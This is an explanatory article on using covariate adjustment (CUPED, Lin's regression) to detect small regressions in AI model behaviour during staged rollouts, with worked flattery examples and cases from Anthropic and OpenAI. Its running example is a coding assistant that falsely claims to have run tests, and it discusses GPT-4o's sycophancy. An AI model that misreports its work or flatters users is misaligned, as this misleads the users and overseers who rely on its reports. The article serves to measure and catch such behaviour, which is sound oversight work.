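# Covariate adjustment for detecting small changes in AI model behaviour during staged rollouts

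## Staged rollouts and the small changes they must detect

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new AI model to a growing share of users and decides at each stage whether to continue, pause or reverse. In a randomised rollout, the developer chooses at random who gets the new model first, then compares those users' conversations with those of users still on the old model. Covariate adjustment is a statistical method that makes this comparison more precise by using what the developer knew about the users before the split. Some users get false or harmful replies from any model more often than others do because of the kind of work they bring. If one group happens to contain more of these users, its rate of bad replies will be higher for reasons unrelated to the new model, and adjustment removes part of that difference.

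Precision matters because the changes of interest are often small. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on Microsoft's Azure Copilot, Burns (2025) observed that new models and prompts rarely either clearly work or clearly fail. A change may improve some replies and worsen others, so a regression shows up only across many conversations. A small change can still do a lot of harm. In a product with 100 million weekly users, if the share who get a dangerous answer rises by 0.1 percentage points, 100,000 more people get one each week.

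### How a staged rollout works

Software engineers used staged rollouts long before chatbots existed, usually calling them "canarying". Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release engineering, gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests. If engineers send it to everyone, 20% of all requests fail until they fix it. If they send it to 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail, and they can easily reverse the release. Developers must also record which version served each request, because an overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise, but a 20% rate on the new version is hard to miss when the old version has almost no errors.

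It makes sense to randomise a chatbot rollout by user. A typical system turns each account's identifier into a pseudo-random number and gives the new model to accounts below some threshold. Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% adds new users without moving anyone back to the old model. Users on the new model form the treatment arm, and those who keep the old one form the control arm. Randomising each request separately would be simpler, but Google points out that a reply from the new version may change the client's next request, which may then go to the old version. In a conversation, replies normally affect later requests, because every turn (one user message and the model's reply to it) builds on the turns before.

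*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes staged rollouts at LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year. The average experiment took four stages of about six days each, or nearly a month, to reach all users. Xu, Duan and Huang thought much of that time was wasted because teams treated every stage alike. They proposed using the early stages to limit damage and measuring the effect at the stage with half the users in each arm. An even split gives the most precise estimate because the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/(*q*(1−*q*)), where *q* is the share of users who get the new version, and this is smallest at 50%. With the same total number of users, the variance is about five times as large at a 5% share and 25 times as large at 1%.

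The stage that exposes the fewest people is also the least able to reveal a subtle harm. Xu and colleagues argued that staying at a small share for a long time can do more damage than moving quickly to a larger one. In their example, a 1% loss of revenue would go undetected in two weeks at a 10% share, and would lose more money in total than two days at 50%, which would be enough to detect it. The argument also applies to harms that add up across users, but it is much harder to accept where a single bad reply could be grave.

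*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) turns the same trade-off into a rule. The expected damage is the number of treated users multiplied by the estimated effect per user, and the next stage is made as large as a preset risk tolerance allows. The share of users treated can only rise, to at most 50%, or drop to zero.

Many staged rollouts do not randomise users. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), Meta's engineers begin with a few machines or a small region and expand from there. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose developers first ran it on traffic that the old system was still answering, then gave it a little live traffic, then expanded by region and language. These schemes work well for catching breakdowns but poorly for measuring a small change in behaviour,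 because people in different regions ask for different things.

### What the comparison estimates

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) concisely sets out the standard vocabulary, which comes from the theory of randomised trials. The running example here is a coding assistant that claims to have run a test it never ran. The outcome *Y* is 1 if a user receives such a reply during the week and 0 otherwise.

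Each user *i* has two potential outcomes. $Y_i(1)$ is what would happen with the new model and $Y_i(0)$ what would happen with the old one. A given programmer might receive a false claim from the new model and none from the old, but the developer only ever sees one of the two, since nobody spends the same week twice. The average treatment effect is the mean of the difference over all *n* users in the experiment:

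$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right]$$

If 1.1% of users would get a false claim under the new model and 1.0% under the old one, the average treatment effect is 0.1 percentage points.

The developer cannot compute that number, but can estimate it by the difference in means, which is the average outcome in the treatment arm minus the average in the control arm:

$$\hat\tau = \bar Y_{1}-\bar Y_{0}$$

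If 230 of 20,000 users in the treatment arm get a false claim and 200 of 20,000 in the control arm do, the estimate is 0.15 points. Random assignment guarantees that such estimates are right on average over all the ways the draw could have gone. Any single draw will miss by some amount, and the standard error measures the typical size of the miss:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_0^2}{n_0}}$$

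Here $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the variances of the outcome within each arm, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of users. With 20,000 users per arm and rates near 1%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the true effect in the example. An estimate of 0.15 percentage points is therefore compatible with no effect.

Arbour and colleagues analysed a trial of a new search ranking on a large online platform, with 2,500 users drawn from each arm. They estimated a gain of 0.038 successful conversions per user, with a standard error of 0.025. If the ranking had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time.

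Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. In the coding example, 20,000 users in each arm give a power of about 17% to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Roughly five such rollouts in six would therefore miss a real rise of that size. The developer needs about 163,000 users in each arm to reach the customary 80% power. If only 5% of users get the new version, LinkedIn's variance rule puts the requirement at about 1.7 million users in total.

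Extending a rollout stage improves precision less than one might expect. At LinkedIn, Xu and colleagues found that for almost every metric the gain from running longer shrank sharply after the first week, and that one week at 10% exposure gave a tighter estimate than two weeks at 5%. They also explained that millions of daily visitors were still too few because 60% of experiments affected less than a tenth of active users and many metrics were very noisy. A developer who needs more precision can expose more people to a model it is unsure about, or it can reduce the noise in its metrics.

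Adjusting for covariates can reduce the noise. A covariate is a measured fact about a user or prompt that helps to predict the outcome, such as the number of false claims the old model made to that user in the month before the rollout.

### Why the control arm must run at the same time

Google advises against giving everyone the new model at once and comparing metrics from before and after, because time is among the largest sources of change in any metric. A comparison of a weekday with a weekend, for example, mostly measures the difference between weekdays and weekends. A chatbot's metrics can also shift with school terms, tax deadlines, news events that lead thousands of people to ask the same thing, and the developer's own changes to system prompts and settings. A control arm that runs alongside the treatment arm is exposed to the same influences, so their effects largely cancel when the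 two arms are compared.

These effects cancel out only if they are the same in both arms. Google notes that the two versions often share infrastructure, so a fault in one can degrade the other and leave the difference between them looking normal. It recommends checking absolute levels as well. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that the literature on canarying concerns ordinary software, and that applying it to models released while the incoming data are shifting "has received little formal treatment".

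### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is a public example of how hard a modest decline is to detect. In spring 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic investigated and published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
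| Faulty clearing of earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

These were changes to the product's settings, caching and prompts, not new models. The first was a deliberate trade, as internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits. The second was a bug. Engineers meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the code kept discarding it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Code review and automated tests missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments obscured it, so finding the cause took more than a week. The third change had shown no regression in several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only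 when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the prompt's lines one at a time.

Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic wrote that together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company had begun investigating reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The timing of complaints was also a poor guide to when the problems occurred. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the discontent in *Fortune* on 14 April, when by Anthropic's dates the first two problems were already fixed and the third had not yet shipped.

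It would have been hard to separate the effects of these changes by comparing one week with the next. Two of them overlapped for almost a fortnight, and the third shipped on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched got a new model and a new prompt together. Separate random arms for each change could have isolated the effects. Anthropic reported no such comparison for any of the three, and the 3% figure comes from a test on set tasks, not from live users. Randomisation alone might still not have revealed the caching bug. Suppose one user in twenty resumed an idle session in a given week, and the bug spoiled the work of a fifth of those users. The average over the whole arm would move by one percentage point.

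Anthropic promised to put any future change that might reduce a model's intelligence through a broader set of evaluations, a soak period (time under observation before wider release) and a gradual rollout.

### What developers say about their live experiments

OpenAI has said the most about its staged rollouts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it described running a randomised test on a small number of users once a candidate model has passed its safety checks. The outcomes were thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measure whether people like the model, and OpenAI conceded that its tests had lacked the right signals to catch the flattery in its GPT-4o update of April 2025. A LessWrong post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, makes the broader complaint that such tests usually optimise for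 keeping users.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose experimentation platform it already used, and making Statsig's founder head of engineering for ChatGPT and Codex (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). The brand and outside customers have since moved to the analytics firm Amplitude, a move Statsig (2026) dates to 5 May 2026. The original team stayed at OpenAI, according to MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers*.

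The evidence of what that team does comes mainly from job advertisements, which are weak evidence because they describe the work a company wants done. *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation* lists ChatGPT, Codex and "model measurement" among the groups that use Statsig to introduce changes and roll them forward or back. *Data Scientist, Core Experimentation* includes variance reduction among the problems to work on and lists experience in areas such as CUPED, a widely used form of covariate adjustment based on data from before the experiment, as a qualification. The safety teams advertise separately, and OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* covers designing experiments and estimating how common harmful behaviour is, but does not mention adjustment. Anthropic's *Data Scientist, Product* lists skill in controlled experiments as a qualification and includes a position devoted to model launches,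 but does not mention adjustment either.

OpenAI has estimated how often its models misbehave in live traffic, across 19 categories of misalignment and safety failure, using roughly 200,000 conversations or more per model. On its alignment blog, it compared these estimates with the models' replies to old public prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast such rates before release by having the candidate model write the next reply in past conversations. This method does not randomly split live users.

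So at least one laboratory has both a platform whose staff work on variance reduction and graders that count misbehaviour in production. No laboratory appears to have published an account of combining the two by applying covariate adjustment to a safety metric while a new model rolls out, though this may well happen in private.

Covariates used for adjustment should make the comparison between the old and new models more precise without biasing it. A user's record from before the split is safe to use because the new model cannot have affected it. The prompts a user writes during the rollout probably predict the replies far better, but adjusting for them could bias the comparison because the new model may already have changed what the user asks.

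## How covariate adjustment works

CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data) is a simple form of covariate adjustment that needs only one number per user from before the split. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it for experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The idea came from computer simulation, where analysts make an estimate less noisy by subtracting another noisy quantity whose true average they already know.

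In a rollout, the second quantity is the gap between the two arms before anyone had the new model. Its expected value is zero, because at that point the arms differed only by chance. If users in the treatment arm were already getting more flattering replies than users in the control arm, they will probably continue to, whichever model they use. The developer can estimate how much of the current gap the earlier gap predicts and subtract that amount.

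### Deriving the adjustment

Write $Y_i$ for user *i*'s outcome during the test and $X_i$ for the same user's covariate, measured beforehand. Let $D_Y=\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0$ be the difference in means for the outcome and $D_X=\bar X_1-\bar X_0$ the difference in means for the covariate. The adjusted estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{adj}} = D_Y-\theta D_X$$

where θ, the adjustment slope, is a number still to be chosen. Setting θ to zero gives back the plain difference in means.

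Subtracting $\theta D_X$ does not change what the estimate is aiming at. Random assignment gives both arms the same expected covariate average, so $E[D_X]=0$ and

$$E[\hat\tau_{\text{adj}}]=E[D_Y]-\theta E[D_X]=\tau$$

This is true for any fixed θ, as long as the new model cannot have affected the covariate. It does not depend on how *X* and *Y* are related, so a badly chosen covariate can waste effort or add noise but cannot bias the result.

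The choice of θ matters for the variance, which is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau_{\text{adj}})=\mathrm{Var}(D_Y)+\theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D_X)-2\theta\,\mathrm{Cov}(D_Y,D_X)$$

The middle term is noise that the covariate brings in, and the last term is noise that it takes out. The whole expression is a quadratic in θ, so it has a single lowest point, where its derivative is zero:

$$2\theta\,\mathrm{Var}(D_X)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(D_Y,D_X)=0$$

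$$\theta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D_Y,D_X)}{\mathrm{Var}(D_X)}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(Y,X)}{\mathrm{var}(X)}$$

The last step assumes that *X* and *Y* have the same relationship in both arms. Then the covariance and the variance of the arm differences are the user-level figures multiplied by the same factor, $1/n_1+1/n_0$, which cancels. The result is the slope of the straight line that best predicts a user's outcome from the covariate. Putting it back into the variance formula gives

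$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau_{\text{adj}})=\mathrm{Var}(D_Y)\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation between *X* and *Y* across users. The variance reduction is therefore ρ², and because of the square, weak covariates help very little.

| Correlation ρ | Variance reduction | Fall in standard error | Equivalent increase in users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 1.3 times |
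| 0.6 | 36% | 20% | 1.6 times |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 2.0 times |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 5.3 times |

With several covariates, each gets its own slope, and $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the covariates jointly predict, replaces ρ². Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* calls the quantity in the last column, $1/(1-R^2)$, the "effective traffic multiplier", and the company shows it to its experimenters for every adjusted metric. The same article distinguishes CUPED, which reduces the variance of the estimated effect without changing the data, from capping extreme values or taking logarithms, which reduce the variance of the data itself.

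The developer has to estimate θ, but small errors matter little because the variance is a quadratic function of θ and is almost flat near its minimum. An estimate that is 20% too high or too low loses only 4% of the available variance reduction. Any value between zero and twice the ideal θ gives a lower variance than no adjustment.

### Correcting a chance imbalance

Suppose a developer scores each user's conversations for flattery using a grader, an AI model that labels replies for a specified misbehaviour. Each arm of the test has 50,000 users. The scores have a standard deviation of 20 points both before and during the test, and the correlation between users' scores in the two periods is 0.6.

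During the test, the treatment arm averages 0.30 points more flattery than the control arm. The standard error is $\sqrt{20^2/50{,}000+20^2/50{,}000}$, or 0.126, so the estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero (a z-score of 2.4). If the new model had no effect, a gap this large would turn up in about 2% of rollouts, so most analysts would call it a regression.

The developer then checks the scores from before the test, when everybody was on the old model, and finds that the treatment arm was already 0.20 points higher. Both standard deviations are 20, so the slope equals the correlation, 0.6. The adjusted difference is $0.30-0.6\times0.20=0.18$. The standard error falls to $0.126\times\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.101$.

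| | Difference in means | CUPED |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rise in flattery | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Standard error | 0.126 | 0.101 |
| z-score | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.05 to 0.55 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The evidence for a regression is now weaker, even though the measurement is more precise. The new interval includes zero, but it also includes rises larger than the original 0.30, so the developer has not shown that the new model is harmless.

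The randomisation worked as intended. With arms of this size, about one random split in nine produces a starting gap of 0.20 or more in either direction. Randomisation balances the arms only on average, but the developer has to make a decision from a single split. Given this starting gap, we would expect the treatment arm to score 0.12 points higher even if the two models were identical. The unadjusted test compares 0.30 with zero, although 0.12 would be a fairer benchmark.

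The correction can just as easily increase the estimated difference. If the treatment arm had started 0.20 points lower, the same raw difference of 0.30 would have become 0.42, with a z-score above 4. A developer who looked only at the raw figures would have underestimated a serious regression.

Subtracting the whole starting gap, which is the same as comparing each arm's change since the month before, would give 0.10. This over-corrects. Part of any user's unusually high score in one month is luck that will not recur in the next, so only some of the gap carries over. Subtracting all of it gives a standard error of 0.113, which is lower than with no adjustment but higher than with CUPED. If the correlation were below 0.5, the standard error would be larger than with no adjustment.

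The adjustment removes only the imbalance that the covariate can predict. The arms will also differ by chance in ways nobody measured, and the remaining standard error of 0.101 allows for those differences.

### The Bing result

Deng and colleagues reported in 2013 that CUPED cut variance by about 50% on Bing's experimentation system, which they described as getting the same statistical power from half the users or in half the time. The comparison with time probably understates the benefit. The LinkedIn engineers found that running an experiment for longer adds little precision after the first week, so doubling the duration would usually reduce variance by less than half.

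By the formula above, a 50% reduction in variance requires a correlation of about 0.71 between users' behaviour before and during the experiment. A search engine is well placed to reach that because it can recognise many of the same users from month to month, it already has records of their behaviour, and someone who searches a lot in March will probably search a lot in April.

Covariate adjustment has helped less in other settings. Microsoft examined 12 weeks of week-long experiments on two surfaces of one product. On one surface, more than 68% of the metrics had a traffic multiplier of 1.05 or less, so the adjustment had almost no effect. On the other, more than 55% had a multiplier above 1.2. Those thresholds correspond to correlations of about 0.2 and 0.4. A review of eight social-policy experiments, which Winston Lin cites in the paper discussed below, found that covariates explained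 more than 30% of the variance only when they included an earlier measurement of the outcome and the outcome was a standardised test score or Medicaid costs.

The 50% figure is therefore a good result for a stable habit, and it would be a mistake to plan a rollout around it. Before the rollout, a developer can measure how well a user's past flattery score predicts the next one by correlating users' scores from two earlier months.

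### CUPED as regression

Statisticians were adjusting experiments long before CUPED, by a method usually called regression adjustment or analysis of covariance. It fits the equation

$$Y_i=\alpha+\tau T_i+\beta X_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is 1 for users in the treatment arm and 0 for the others, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The fitted value of τ is the estimated effect.

It takes only two lines of algebra to see that this is the same calculation. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the values that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Whatever β turns out to be, the best α and τ make the errors in each arm average zero. That means

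$$\bar Y_0=\hat\alpha+\hat\beta\bar X_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar Y_1=\hat\alpha+\hat\tau+\hat\beta\bar X_1$$

and subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0)-\hat\beta(\bar X_1-\bar X_0)$$

This is the CUPED formula, with the regression coefficient $\hat\beta$ as the adjustment slope.

Miller (2022) connected CUPED to regression while building it into a commercial experimentation platform. In *You Can't Spell CUPED Without Frisch-Waugh-Lovell*, he argued that CUPED's inventors had "simply reinvented partial linear regressions, perhaps without knowing it". The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, which goes back to 1933, shows how to split one regression into steps. Many CUPED implementations first predict the outcome from the covariate, then compare the average prediction error in each arm. Their estimates differ slightly from those of a single regression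 because the covariate and the assignment are somewhat correlated in any real sample, but the difference vanishes as the sample grows.

Seeing CUPED as a regression gave Miller the idea of adding assignments from other experiments as covariates. Companies run many experiments at once, and each one that has an effect adds some variance to the outcomes of the others. The assignments are random, so including them causes no bias, and Miller thought it could reduce the required sample size by a few percent.

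Alex Deng, one of CUPED's inventors, has since argued that it is more than regression. In *From Augmentation to Decomposition*, Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023) agreed that the two methods match for simple averages in large samples, but pointed out that CUPED can be used with any estimate and any correction term whose expected value is zero. It can adjust a ratio, such as false claims per thousand turns, or a percentile, such as the flattery score that only 5% of users exceed. The usual regression on individual users is harder to extend to these measures. For a plain average per user, the disagreement makes no practical difference, and a developer can use whichever version its software provides.

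In *CUPED on Steroids*, Pankratev and Arora (2026) extended the method to use many covariates in switchback experiments, which typically alternate a whole market or system between two versions. They also derived an upper limit on how much any covariate adjustment can reduce variance.

### Freedman's objections

Because CUPED is a form of regression, the debate over whether to use regression in randomised experiments applies to it too. David Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, criticised the practice in two papers in 2008. The second, *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, starts from the potential outcomes described earlier, which are fixed for each user, so chance enters only through who gets which model. The textbook regression model instead assumes that the effect is the same for everyone and that each user has a random error with the same variance. Random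 assignment does not make these assumptions true, and Freedman showed that three problems follow.

The adjusted estimate can be biased in small samples. The derivation above treated θ as fixed, but in practice the analyst estimates it from the same data, so the estimation error can be correlated with the chance imbalance that θ multiplies. Freedman built a toy trial with six subjects and three treatments, in which the true difference between two of the treatments was +1. The regression estimate of that difference, averaged over all 15 possible assignments, was about −1.4, which has the wrong sign.

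Adjustment can also make an estimate less precise, even with a large sample. This happens when the covariate is related both to people's outcomes and to how much they respond to the treatment. Freedman gave an example with three equal-sized arms in which adjusting increased the variance.

Finally, the standard errors that regression software prints by default can be wrong in either direction. In another three-arm example, the true variance of the comparison between two arms was 6/*n*, and the usual formula gave 8/*n*. When Freedman made the outcomes in the third arm less variable, the true variance stayed at 6/*n* but the formula gave 5/*n*, which would have made an analyst using it overconfident.

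Freedman also considered outcomes that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a user received a false claim. He thought that random assignment justified logistic regression no better than linear regression for these outcomes. His preliminary calculations suggested that linear regression might be safer, even though logistic regression keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

### Lin's reply

Freedman's critique was influential, and some researchers took it to mean that nobody should use regression to adjust estimates from experiments. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, accepted Freedman's mathematics and framework but argued that in large enough samples the problems are either minor or easy to fix.

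To fix the loss of precision, he let each arm have its own slope. The regression becomes

$$Y_i=\alpha+\tau T_i+\beta(X_i-\bar X)+\gamma T_i(X_i-\bar X)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\bar X$ is the covariate's average over all users in the experiment. The new term, with coefficient γ, is called a treatment-by-covariate interaction. It allows the covariate to predict outcomes more strongly under one model than under the other. The estimated effect is the same as one would get by fitting a separate line in each arm:

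$$\hat\tau=\left[\bar Y_1-\hat\theta_1(\bar X_1-\bar X)\right]-\left[\bar Y_0-\hat\theta_0(\bar X_0-\bar X)\right]$$

Lin used an old problem from survey sampling to explain why this works. A researcher wants to know the average area of a plant's leaves. Measuring area is slow but weighing is quick, so she weighs every leaf and measures the area of only a few. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, she should raise her estimate of the average area. Area need not be exactly proportional to weight, because in a large sample even a line that fits poorly does no harm and usually helps. A developer likewise sees the new model's results only for the treatment arm but has earlier records for everyone in the experiment. It can use those records to estimate the average outcome under each model, then subtract one average from the other.

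Lin proved that, in large samples, this estimate is never less precise than the difference in means, even if the true relationship is far from linear. With two arms of equal size, plain regression without the interaction is just as good. In his example, the right slopes are 10 in one arm and 2 in the other. Suppose the first arm's covariate average is one unit below the overall average and the second arm's is one unit above it. The ideal correction adds 10 to the first arm's mean and subtracts 2 from the second's, which moves the difference by 12. A shared slope of 6 adds 6 and subtracts 6, which also moves it by 12. The shared slope's errors in the two arms cancel only when the arms are the same size, so the interaction matters most when few users have the new model.

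Lin recommended calculating the standard errors with the "robust" or "sandwich" formula, which most statistical software offers. The formula uses the size of each user's own prediction error and does not assume that all users are equally noisy. In large samples, under Freedman's own framework, the resulting standard errors are either correct or slightly too large.

The bias needs no special treatment, because it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of users, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Lin ran a simulation with 1,000 subjects under conditions he had chosen to be difficult for regression. With arms of equal size, the bias was about 0.003 and the standard deviation of the estimate was about 0.047. The bias should matter even less in a rollout with 100,000 users.

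These results come with conditions:

- The developer must assign users at random and use covariates that the treatment cannot affect.
- Each arm must be large, and must have many more users than there are covariates.
- No small group of extreme users may dominate the averages. A flattery score between 0 and 100 is fairly safe in this respect. A count of bad replies per user is less so, because one automated account might send more messages than thousands of ordinary people.
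- The covariates must not be near-duplicates of one another.
- If two candidate models are on trial alongside the old one, each of the three arms needs its own slope. Freedman's examples show what can go wrong when they share one.

Lin suggested a way to test whether a sample is large enough. He took the grades of 157 male students from a trial at a Canadian university, assumed the treatment had no effect, and reassigned the students at random 250,000 times. The 95% confidence intervals, adjusted or not, contained the true value of zero in 94% to 95% of the repetitions, so even this small sample was large enough. A developer can run the same test on data from a past month in which all users had the same model, by splitting the users at random many times and counting how often the planned analysis wrongly reports an effect.

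Freedman wrote that, since randomisation does not justify the models, "almost anything can happen". Lin, in *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments*, called this "too nihilistic", and for large two-arm experiments his argument is stronger. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) presents Lin's estimator as resolving Freedman's critique and as a special case of a broader family of methods that can also use nonlinear models.

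### Which version companies use

Companies that use CUPED calculate θ in different ways. Zhang, Wan and Qin (2025), in *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing*, classified the versions in use and identified which regression each corresponds to. All three researchers are affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

| How the slope is calculated | Companies | Matching regression |
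|---|---|---|
| One slope, from all users pooled together | Booking, Statsig, Walmart | Without interaction, in large samples |
| One slope, from the covariances within each arm | Netflix, Airbnb | With interaction, in large samples |
| A separate slope for each arm | Meta, Microsoft, ByteDance | With interaction, exactly |

When both arms are the same size, or the covariate predicts the outcome equally well under both models, all three versions give the same estimate in large samples. The simplest version therefore works as well as the other two for an evenly split rollout.

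Zhang and colleagues also found a problem with the separate slopes, which depends on whom the conclusion is about. Freedman and Lin asked about the average effect on the users actually in the experiment. A developer deciding whether to continue a rollout mostly cares about people who do not have the new model yet, and the users in the experiment are only a sample of them. For that wider group, the usual variance estimate with separate slopes is too small. The missing amount is

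$$\frac{(\theta_1-\theta_0)^2\,\mathrm{var}(X)}{n}$$

and the remedy is to add it back. The researchers drew repeated samples from real ByteDance data, after artificially making the treatment effect vary between users. With equal arms, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true effect only 86% of the time, and the corrected ones 94.8%. The correction did not cancel the benefit of adjusting, since power was still 79%, compared with 63% for the plain difference in means.

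The error is usually much smaller than that. If the slopes in the flattery example were 0.7 under the new model and 0.5 under the old one, leaving out the correction would understate the standard error by less than 1%. The error becomes serious only if the new model greatly changes which users get flattering replies. The correction takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

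### Choosing covariates before seeing the results

Lin thought the best reasons for preferring unadjusted estimates had little to do with Freedman's theorems. A simple difference in means uses no covariates, but an analyst who adjusts can often choose among many and get different answers from the same data. The analyst may then settle on the answer they prefer, perhaps without quite meaning to.

An analyst with even one covariate can calculate both the raw and the adjusted difference and report whichever is more significant. If the new model has no effect, each test alone gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but reporting the more significant result gives one about 8% of the time when the correlation is 0.6, as in the flattery example. Trying more covariates, different look-back periods or different ways of handling missing records raises this rate further.

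In a safety test, a team may well be tempted to do the opposite. If it wants to ship its model, it would rather report the z-score of 1.8 than the 2.4, and if it tries enough covariates, it has a good chance of finding one that makes a real regression look insignificant. The adjusted figure in the example deserves more trust only if the team decided to use it before seeing the results.

Teams can avoid this problem by writing down the analysis in advance. In a summary of its guidance *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration strongly recommends that companies planning to use covariate adjustment in a primary analysis specify the details in the study protocol or statistical analysis plan. For a model rollout, the plan would name the outcome, the covariates and the period they cover, the rule for users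 with no history, the form of the regression, the standard error, and which estimate will guide the decision. It should also commit the team to adjusting whether or not the arms are unbalanced, because picking covariates for their imbalance is also a way of choosing the analysis after seeing the data.

The developer can also fix the slope, θ, before the rollout. Lin noted that when the covariate is an earlier measurement of the outcome, an analyst can estimate θ by regressing that measurement on a still earlier one. For a June rollout, the developer would regress users' May flattery scores on their April scores. Because the slope then doesn't depend on the June data, this removes the small-sample bias and one opportunity to adjust the analysis after seeing the results.

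Freedman advised researchers to report how well balanced the arms were, then the simple comparison, and only then any regression, with an explanation if the regression and the simple comparison disagree. Lin agreed that the unadjusted figures should come first. In the flattery example, the developer would report the starting gap of 0.20, the raw difference of 0.30 and the adjusted difference of 0.18. Readers could then see that the adjustment removed 0.12 points and check that this is 0.6 times the starting gap.

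## Adjustment when only a few users have the new model

In the flattery example, half the users had the new model. An early rollout stage may give it to only 1%. The versions of CUPED that agree at an even split can then give quite different results, and the simplest can be less precise than no adjustment.

### Which slope is best

Let $p_1$ be the share of users in the treatment arm and $p_0$ the share in the control arm. Let $\theta_1$ be the slope that best predicts a user's outcome from the covariate under the new model, and $\theta_0$ the slope under the old one. The earlier derivation of θ assumed that these were equal. If they differ, the covariance between the two arm differences is

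$$\mathrm{Cov}(D_Y,D_X)=\left(\frac{\theta_1}{p_1}+\frac{\theta_0}{p_0}\right)\frac{\mathrm{var}(X)}{n}$$

Dividing this by $\mathrm{Var}(D_X)=\mathrm{var}(X)/(n\,p_1p_0)$ gives the best common slope:

$$\theta^*=p_0\theta_1+p_1\theta_0$$

$\theta^*$ weights each arm's slope by the other arm's share. At a 1% stage, it is $0.99\,\theta_1+0.01\,\theta_0$, which is almost entirely the new model's slope. A small arm's average covariate is much further from the overall average than a large arm's, so nearly all of the correction applies to the new model's results and should use the new model's slope.

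Ordinary regression without interactions fits one slope to everybody, and 99% of those people are on the old model. In large samples its slope approaches

$$\theta_{\text{reg}}=p_1\theta_1+p_0\theta_0$$

which at a 1% stage is almost entirely the old model's slope. At an even split, the two formulas give the same number.

Lin illustrated the problem with two arms, one nine times the size of the other. The slope is 10 in the larger arm and 2 in the smaller. If the larger arm's covariate average is one unit below the overall average, the smaller arm's is nine units above it. The ideal correction adds 10 to the larger arm's mean and subtracts 18 from the smaller arm's, which changes the difference between the means by 28. Ordinary regression uses a slope of about 9.2 for both arms and changes the difference by about 92.

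### When adjusting is worse than not adjusting

For any common slope θ, the variance of the adjusted estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau_{\text{adj}})=\mathrm{Var}(D_Y)+\theta(\theta-2\theta^*)\,\mathrm{Var}(D_X)$$

A positive slope therefore does harm when it is more than twice $\theta^*$. For ordinary regression with 1% of users treated, that happens when

$$0.01\,\theta_1+0.99\,\theta_0>2\,(0.99\,\theta_1+0.01\,\theta_0)$$

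which simplifies to $\theta_0>2.03\,\theta_1$. If both slopes are positive and the old model's is more than about twice the new model's, the developer would do better not to adjust.

The table below applies the formula to flattery scores at a 1% rollout stage, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points in both arms and both periods. It compares each method's variance with that of the difference in means.

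| Old model's slope | New model's slope | Ordinary regression | Best common slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −36% | −36% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −12% | −16% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −1% | −9% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | +11% | −4% |
| 0.6 | 0 | +35% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −27% | −36% |

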